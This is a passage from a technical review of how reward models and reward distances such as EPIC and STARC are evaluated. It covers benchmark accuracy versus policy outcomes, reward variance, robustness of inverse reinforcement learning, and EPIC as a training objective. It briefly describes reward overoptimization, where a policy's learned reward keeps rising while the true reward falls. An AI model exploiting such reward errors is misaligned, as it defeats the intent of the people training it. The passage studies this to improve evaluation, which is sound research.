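| Prompt 2, answer 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Raw correlation with true reward | | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Correlation after centring | | −1 | 1 |

Model A's raw scores correlate strongly with the true reward because both are much higher for the first prompt, so the plain Pearson distance is only 0.20. But A ranks the answers to each prompt in reverse order, and centring raises the distance to 1. Model B equals the true reward apart from offsets of −8 and 8, so centring reduces its distance from 0.98 to 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy for A lowers the mean true reward on each prompt by 0.58 relative to the initial model, while the optimal policy for B raises it by 0.58.

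### When the offset matters

Engineers sometimes compare a reward model's scores across prompts, for example when they score answers to many prompts and keep the best 30% as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variation in these ratings.

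Six reward models selected answers with mean ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's mean score, estimated from 12 separate answers, lowered these ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 because it moved selections away from the prompts with the best answers. The ratings fell most for a model trained only on pairs of answers. That model's per-prompt offsets evidently contained useful information, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine them.

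Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models with and without a term that fits each prompt's mean rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the models without this term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs right versus 75.3%, but they selected answers rated 0.12 lower. This per-prompt offset is irrelevant to training a policy but can be valuable for filtering data, so whether to discard it depends on the use.

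### Accuracy on pairs of answers

The usual test of a reward model measures its accuracy on pairs of answers and requires no numerical true reward. People, or a program that checks answers, mark the better answer in each pair, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores that answer higher. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark of this kind, consists of prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected answer.

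Accuracy does not depend on offsets, which is right for policy training, but like TAC it also does not depend on the size of score gaps. Suppose a language model writes a good and a bad answer equally often. A reward model that scores the good answer higher has 100% accuracy on this pair whether the gap is 2 or 0.02, but at β = 1 the optimal policy writes the good answer 88% of the time with the larger gap and 50.5% of the time with the smaller one.

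Accuracy also gives little information about how a reward model scores answers that only an optimised policy would write. Suppose the initial model produces a bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 20 points above everything else. A test set of a few thousand pairs will almost certainly omit it. At β = 1, however, the optimal policy multiplies the answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and writes it more than 99% of the time. Less extreme errors of this kind produce the pattern that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, in which the true reward rises at first and then often falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

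Best-of-n sampling optimizes a reward model's score less strongly than reinforcement learning does. The language model writes n answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the bad answer above would be among them for only about one prompt in 62,500. The size of the gaps between scores also doesn't matter, because only the top answer is used. Accuracy should therefore predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

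### Early tests of accuracy as a predictor

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising the learned model by the gain from optimising the true reward itself.

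Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared middling answers with poor ones, while those for PPO compared very good answers with middling ones. This makes sense if PPO soon moves the policy beyond middling answers.

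*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluated reward models using human judgements of the policies trained with them. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, which gave a chosen and a rejected answer per prompt. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with DPO, a method that adjusts a language model directly towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from.

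Accuracy on a separate set of human-judged pairs was the best predictor of these votes. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but the nine models were chosen partly for high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation unreliable. The design also favoured accuracy as a predictor, since each reward model only had to rank answers from the initial model. Training could not be affected by the size of the gaps between rewards, or by errors on answers the initial model would never write.

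### Results since 2025

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. One of the six categories contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". There, a reward model also gets credit if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for the right ones.

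Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results on other tasks. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on 17 of the models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 50% to 68% produced similarly good ones. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to build a reward model from their own language model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one.

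Other studies show a similar divide between best-of-n and policy training. *ToolRM* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between accuracy on a tool-use benchmark and best-of-32 results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reported that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer.

The choice of test pairs can matter a great deal. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on the multilingual benchmark M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation between policies trained with 17 reward models, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%.

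*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts correlated only weakly with policy performance (0.37), while a score that also took the reasons into account correlated strongly (0.95). The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes it hard to predict performance from them.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of policy training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model and negative in some settings.

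| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| *ToolRM* | 11 | best-of-32 | 0.84 on average |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-n | 0.75 (rank) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | up to 0.80 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 (rank) |
| *R-Align* | – | reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
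| Shang and colleagues | 13 | reinforcement learning | below 0.4 (rank) |

These figures come from different tasks and tests, so small differences between them mean little. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than it predicted PPO results.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

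*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) explains part of the gap with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. If this variance is low, training gets little signal, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

In a simplified policy, each answer has its own parameter, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. Without a KL penalty, training then changes the logit of answer y at the rate

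π(y) · (r(y) − mean score)

where π(y) is the current probability of y and the mean is over the policy's own answers. If two equally likely answers score 1 and 0, the better one's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, it grows at 0.0025, a hundred times more slowly.

Razin and colleagues prove for language models in general that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. For the simplified policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This can happen when the inaccurate model gives a very good answer a much higher score than all the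 others. With best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, again using another reward model as the true reward. Five learned reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying a reward by 10 would multiply its variance by 100.

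| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance across the six models, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Early in training, some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models and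 sometimes fell.

The negative correlations depend heavily on the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve a policy. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers both fall from the top of the table to the bottom, so we can't tell from these five which one matters. The evidence that variance has its own effect comes from the compressed model and the true reward.

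Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not the largest gains in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

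### Errors that help training

The same growth formula shows how an error can speed up training. Suppose a policy produces an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The mean reward is −0.44, so the excellent answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37. The policy shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer and can then stay there for a long time. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer's logit grows.

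Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. They found a similar effect in experiments on partial credit, in which a language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers taught it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

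Other errors make little difference. Training usually makes any answer that scores below the policy's current average less likely, so its exact score rarely matters. Errors on very rare answers are also harmless for a while, but this is guaranteed only if the initial probability of those answers is exponentially small in the length of training. Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust accuracy so that it does not penalize a wrongly ranked pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted policies better, but its correlation with the gain in true reward also stayed below 0.4.

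They object that existing measures for comparing two reward functions leave out these effects on training. The objection holds for EPIC and its successors, which concern the policies that a reward favours, not how training reaches them. Dividing scores by their size also removes some of the relevant information. If an engineer measures that size on the centred scores of answers from the initial policy, every reward model ends up with an average reward variance of 1, whatever its variance was before.

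### Why reward distances are rare here

No published work appears to apply EPIC, DARD, SRRD or a STARC distance to reward models that score text answers. The nearest case is *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, which uses EPIC for vision-language reward models in control tasks. One obstacle is that the true reward is usually unknown, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes.

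This obstacle does not apply to experiments that use one reward model as the truth for others, and Wen and colleagues came close to testing a distance in such an experiment. With five answers per prompt, they measured the Pearson correlation between true and learned scores, which ignores offsets and scale if computed within each prompt. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.685 with PPO results, compared with 0.671 for accuracy on the same answers. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so taking account of the size of the gaps between scores added little. But their reward models differed only in the share of flipped labels, and models with more varied faults might give a different result.

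Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a more direct measure. Let r* be the true reward. For each prompt, the optimal policy under a KL penalty changes the mean true reward by exactly

Cov(r*, exp(βr) / E[exp(βr)])

where the covariance and the mean are over answers from the initial language model. Adding an offset to either reward has no effect. An engineer can estimate this quantity from sampled answers without training a policy.

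When β is small, exp(βr)/E[exp(βr)] is close to 1 + β(r − E[r]), so the gain is approximately

β · ρ · σ* · σ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards within the prompt, and σ* and σ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards. The distance between centred rewards depends on correlations like ρ, while σ² is the variance of the learned reward. Under a strong KL penalty, a good reward model therefore needs both a high correlation and enough variance. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that accuracy and variance together predicted best.

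As β grows, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few answers with the highest scores, and the correlation over ordinary answers matters less. An estimate from 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million answer in the earlier example, so it would predict a gain even though the optimal policy would do badly. Actual training may also stop far from that optimum. In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain for a given KL divergence, while PPO, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO fell well short.

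## What the distances have shown about reward learning methods

A reward distance can also test the methods that learn rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, so it needs a model of how the demonstrator's reward turns into behaviour. The usual models assume that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from random mistakes, but people do not. Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to work out how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong. Their version halves the L2 distance, so opposite rewards are at distance 1.

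### A definition of robustness

Let f(R) be the policy that the learner expects from a demonstrator with reward R, and let g(R) be the policy that the demonstrator actually follows. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁,R₂) ≤ ε.
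2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁,R₂) ≤ ε.
3. For every policy that g can produce, some reward makes f produce it too.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

The first condition matters most because it limits the error in the learned reward. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is right. It excludes lucky cases in which f maps two very different rewards to the same behaviour but g never produces that behaviour.

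Skalse and Abate apply this definition to three models of a demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator takes all the best actions equally often. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator favours better actions, and β sets how strongly. A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises its return plus α times the entropy of its choices, which measures how random they are.

| Assumed demonstrator | What the learner gets wrong | Smallest ε that the theorems leave possible |
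|---|---|---|
| Optimal | anything | a positive number that depends on the environment |
| Boltzmann-rational | β | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy | α | 0 |
| Any of the three | the discount, however slightly | 0.5 |
| Any of the three | the dynamics, however slightly | 0.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy | the policy, by up to any δ > 0 | 1 |

The optimal model fails the second condition. Suppose an agent has one state and three actions, A, B and C, and always chooses A. It may like B almost as much as A and hate C, or like C almost as much as A and hate B. The learner cannot tell which, even with unlimited data and the right model, yet after centring, the two rewards can be nearly 120° apart, a STARC distance of 0.87.

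A wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the reward, and the distance does not depend on scale. For example, a demonstrator with β = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and rewards twice as large. The same holds for α in the maximum-entropy model.

Skalse and Abate also characterise every mistake that the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models can tolerate. Each model is ε-robust exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. For example, a person whose true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 might choose as if B were worth 2.2. The learner then infers a reward about 0.06 away from the true one.

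Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, such a demonstrator may distort the canonical reward by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times its length, or about 20% for ε = 0.1. The original paper has ε/2 in place of ε, which would allow only 10%, because its formula doesn't account for the factor of 1/2 in the distance. The longer follow-up by Skalse and Abate has the right formula. Both papers also describe rewards at distance 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but with that factor they are 60° apart.

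### A wrong discount or wrong dynamics

The proof of the theorem about discounts uses a reward S that is pure shaping at one discount but not at another. If the demonstrator uses the first discount, S and −S produce identical behaviour, so the learner must return the same reward for both. At the second discount, S and −S are opposites, so the distance between them is 1. The learner's answer is therefore at least 0.5 away from one of them, by the triangle inequality. The proof of the theorem about dynamics works the same way, with redistribution in place of shaping.

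These proofs allow rewards of any size. In the two-state environment, suppose the true reward R is 1 for arriving in state 2. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator uses a discount of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.91. Under either discount, an action that leads to state 1 is worse than the alternative by exactly 1, so R itself explains the behaviour perfectly. Shaping R with Φ(2) = −200 at the assumed discount gives another reward that fits equally well:

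| Transition | True reward R | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 1 | −181 |
| Stay in 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 0 | 200 |

At the true discount, the second reward is equivalent to −R, as in the earlier example with these two discounts. A learner that prefers small rewards would choose R here and make no error. If the discounts differed by only 0.001, the misleading reward would need values ten times as large.

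Skalse and Abate answer that no preference of this kind can help in general. If two rewards at distance 1 fit the data equally well, any rule for choosing among the candidates will pick a reward at least 0.5 away from one of the two. Assumptions about the true reward alone don't help either, because for every true reward there is a distant one that fits the data equally well. A guarantee needs a restriction on both the true reward and the reward the learner picks.

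The learner is unlikely to know the discount exactly. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount exponentially. But the theorems concern the worst reward that fits, not the one a learner would typically return. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of the demonstrator caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

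These questions would have no useful answer under EPIC. Skalse and Abate show that redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. All three demonstrators behave identically under both rewards, so even a perfect model fails the second condition for every ε below 1. They take this as a reason to use STARC, but the large EPIC distance is a fair warning for someone who plans to use the reward under different dynamics.

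### Slightly wrong observations

A learner rarely sees the exact policy that its model f predicts, because the demonstrator may depart from the model and a finite number of demonstrations gives only an estimate of the policy. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether f is ε-robust to every demonstrator whose policy is within δ of f's prediction and is one that f could produce for some reward. They prove that this holds if and only if f maps any two rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart.

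The zero reward breaks this condition. Let R be 1 for action A and −1 for action B in an environment with one state. For any c > 0, normalisation turns cR into R and −cR into −R, so the distance between them is 1 however small c is. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 has no such jump:

| c | Chooses A under cR | Chooses A under −cR | STARC distance | Choices needed to tell them apart |
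|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1 | about 7 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 1 | about 400 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 | about 40,000 |

The last column gives the number of choices needed for the true share to be two standard errors from 50%. This number grows in proportion to 1/c², so no fixed amount of data is enough for every reward.

The same argument works for any model f whose policy varies continuously with the reward. As c shrinks, cR and −cR both approach the zero reward, so f(cR) and f(−cR) both approach f(0). For any δ > 0, some c therefore makes these two policies differ by less than δ. A demonstrator that follows f for every reward except cR and −cR, where it swaps the two policies, never departs from f by more than δ. But when its reward is cR, the learner infers −cR. Continuous models are therefore not ε-robust to such departures for any ε below 1, however small δ is.

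This agrees with Theorem 3 of Skalse and Abate, which also shows that the problem remains when all rewards must have the same L2 norm, so that none is close to zero. Shaping can make a reward large enough to meet this requirement. In the example, rewards of 10.01 for A and 9.99 for B are large, but the preference between the actions is as weak as before. The proof adds the same large shaping term to cR and −cR, which keeps their norms equal and leaves them at distance 1.

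Limits on size do work for the Boltzmann-rational model if they apply after canonicalisation, which removes shaping. Canonical rewards with lengths between a positive minimum and a finite maximum form a closed and bounded set, on which f is continuous and gives a different policy for each reward. The inverse of f is therefore continuous, so sufficiently similar policies must come from similar rewards. In the example, if c is at least 0.1, the demonstrator chooses A at least 55% or at most 45% of the time, so an error of less than 10 percentage points cannot make a reward look like its opposite.

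The upper limit is necessary because very large rewards make a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator almost optimal. With rewards of 20, 10 and 0 for three actions, it chooses the first more than 99.99% of the time. The same is true with rewards of 20, 0 and 10, even though the distance between the two reward functions is 0.5.

### A real danger or an artefact

The jump at zero is arguably an artefact, because a demonstrator with a reward near zero has little preference about what happens. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, always taking the wrong action loses 0.02 of reward per step, or 2 in total after discounting, and this loss goes to zero as c does. Skalse and Abate call the example "not too concerning by itself", since neither a person nor a learning algorithm is likely to have such a reward.

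Skalse and Abate note that every sound and complete distance has this jump, whatever norm it uses. Soundness alone is enough to explain why. For any c > 0, switching from the best policy under cR to the worst raises the return under −cR and loses the whole range of returns under cR. A sound distance must satisfy loss ≤ U × range × distance, so the distance between cR and −cR is at least 1/U, however small c is. Any distance that bounds regret as a share of the possible returns must therefore jump at zero.

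A reversed reward may be dangerous because behaviour does not reveal the size of a reward. A Boltzmann-rational policy depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a demonstrator who chooses A 50.5% of the time may have rewards of ±0.01 and β = 1, or rewards of ±1,000 and β = 0.00001. In the second case, the demonstrator cares a great deal but chooses almost at random, perhaps because the decision is confusing. An agent that maximises the reversed reward then loses 2,000 per step, compared with 0.02 in the first case. It also takes the wrong action every time, whereas the demonstrator took it only about half the time.

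The sign of the whole reward is in doubt only if behaviour is close to what the model predicts for the zero reward, which for these models means choosing at random. If a demonstrator is almost random in one decision but has clear preferences in the others, reversing the weak preference barely changes the distance. A learning algorithm can detect near-random behaviour in the data and decline to infer a reward. The problems identified by the theorems about discounts and dynamics are harder to avoid, since they also arise with demonstrators who have strong preferences.

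### EPIC as a training objective

Computing the EPIC distance requires only reward values, so a learning algorithm can try to minimise it. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, describe their method, IRM, as the first to do this. They start with a robot that has practised many behaviours without being given a task. A vector z selects one of these skills, and a network trained alongside the skills scores how well a transition fits each z. This score serves as the skill's reward.

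The usual way to choose a skill for a new task is to try several and keep the one with the highest return. IRM instead searches for the skill z whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task reward, without taking any steps in the environment. To do this, it must be able to query the task reward anywhere, and it needs rough limits on where the robot and objects can be. It samples states uniformly within those limits, so many of the transitions are impossible.

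The table compares the average return of the chosen skill before any further training. Adeniji and colleagues tested IRM with three search methods, and the table shows IRM's best result for each task.

| Task | IRM, best search | Trying skills out, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Push a block | 80.2 | 75.4 |
| Push past a barrier, easy | 57.5 | 65.5 |
| Push past a barrier, hard | 88.2 | 65.4 |
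| Push through a tunnel, easy | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Push through a tunnel, hard | 58.4 | 14.5 |
| Flip a light switch | 187 | 208 |

IRM roughly matched the trials without needing the environment steps they used. Its large advantages on the two hard tasks are less certain because each result averages only three seeds and, on the barrier and tunnel tasks, the table reports the best of three IRM searches against only one trial-based method. On the hard tunnel task, the three searches scored 58.4, 35.7 and 25.6.

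EPIC suits this use because IRM only has to rank skills within one task, and the experiments on trained policies support EPIC best for comparisons of that kind. A simpler method may be enough if the skills' rewards are linear in z. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds z by linear regression on transitions labelled with the task reward, then rescales the rewards before further training.

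Kim, Yoo and Woo use EPIC to space out learned rewards in the method described earlier, which finds compromises between two experts. Each new reward has a target distance from each of two earlier rewards. The two targets add up to the distance between those earlier rewards, which is the smallest sum the triangle inequality allows. One target is small, so the new reward stays close to one of the earlier two.

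They measured the results by hypervolume, which increases as the policies achieve better combinations of the two goals. Their method scored 15.6% higher on average than AIRL trained on mixtures of the two experts' data. Adding a diffusion model that learned from all the resulting policies raised the advantage to 23.7%. They also replaced EPIC with other distances:

| Distance in the penalty | Hypervolume, running robot | Hypervolume, walking robot |
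|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 3.37 | 2.28 |
| Plain Pearson | 4.02 | 4.96 |
| EPIC | 4.97 | 5.37 |

On the walking robot, most of the improvement comes from ignoring scale, since the plain Pearson distance does nearly as well as EPIC. On the running robot, removing shaping matters more. This is some of the better evidence that canonicalisation helps in practice, though it comes from only two tasks with three seeds each.

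A more direct use is to train a reward network to have a small EPIC distance from labels. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) did this with robot videos in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*. Each frame is labelled with the number of the current subtask, such as 1 for reaching a door handle and 2 for pulling the door, and they treat this number as the true reward. The learned reward depends only on what the robot has just seen, so canonicalisation only subtracts a mean.

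The labels stay constant throughout a subtask, so a reward that matches them too closely gives the robot no guidance until the subtask ends. Kim, Heo and colleagues so add a term that requires later frames of an expert video to score higher than earlier ones by a fixed margin. This margin also sets the scale of the learned reward, which EPIC does not determine. A third term trains the network to recognise the current subtask.

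In a real furniture assembly task, the robot completed an average of 1.10 subtasks before practising with this reward and 2.45 after 150 attempts. With the two alternative rewards, it improved by at most 0.15 subtasks. On two simulated tasks, replacing the EPIC term with ordinary regression on the labels or removing the progress term made the trained policies worse.

The learned rewards were not close to the hand-written ones in the simulated tasks. On four of these tasks, their EPIC distances ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, against 0.56 to 0.71 for the rival methods. Even so, in a few tasks, policies trained on the learned reward were better than those trained on the hand-written one. In the furniture task the distance was 0.07, but Kim, Heo and colleagues measured it against the same kind of label that the network was trained to match.

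*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a further reason not to treat closeness to a hand-written reward as the goal. When language models revised their reward programs, the trained policies improved, but the programs did not get closer to the benchmark's reward. Across tasks, the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 for one set of robots and 0.08 for another, although it reached −0.4 and 0.4 on individual tasks. The distances used only transitions from a competent policy, so they are weak evidence of how a reward guides a policy early in training. A benchmark's reward is also one of many that can teach the task, and a search that minimised the distance to it would have rejected good alternatives.
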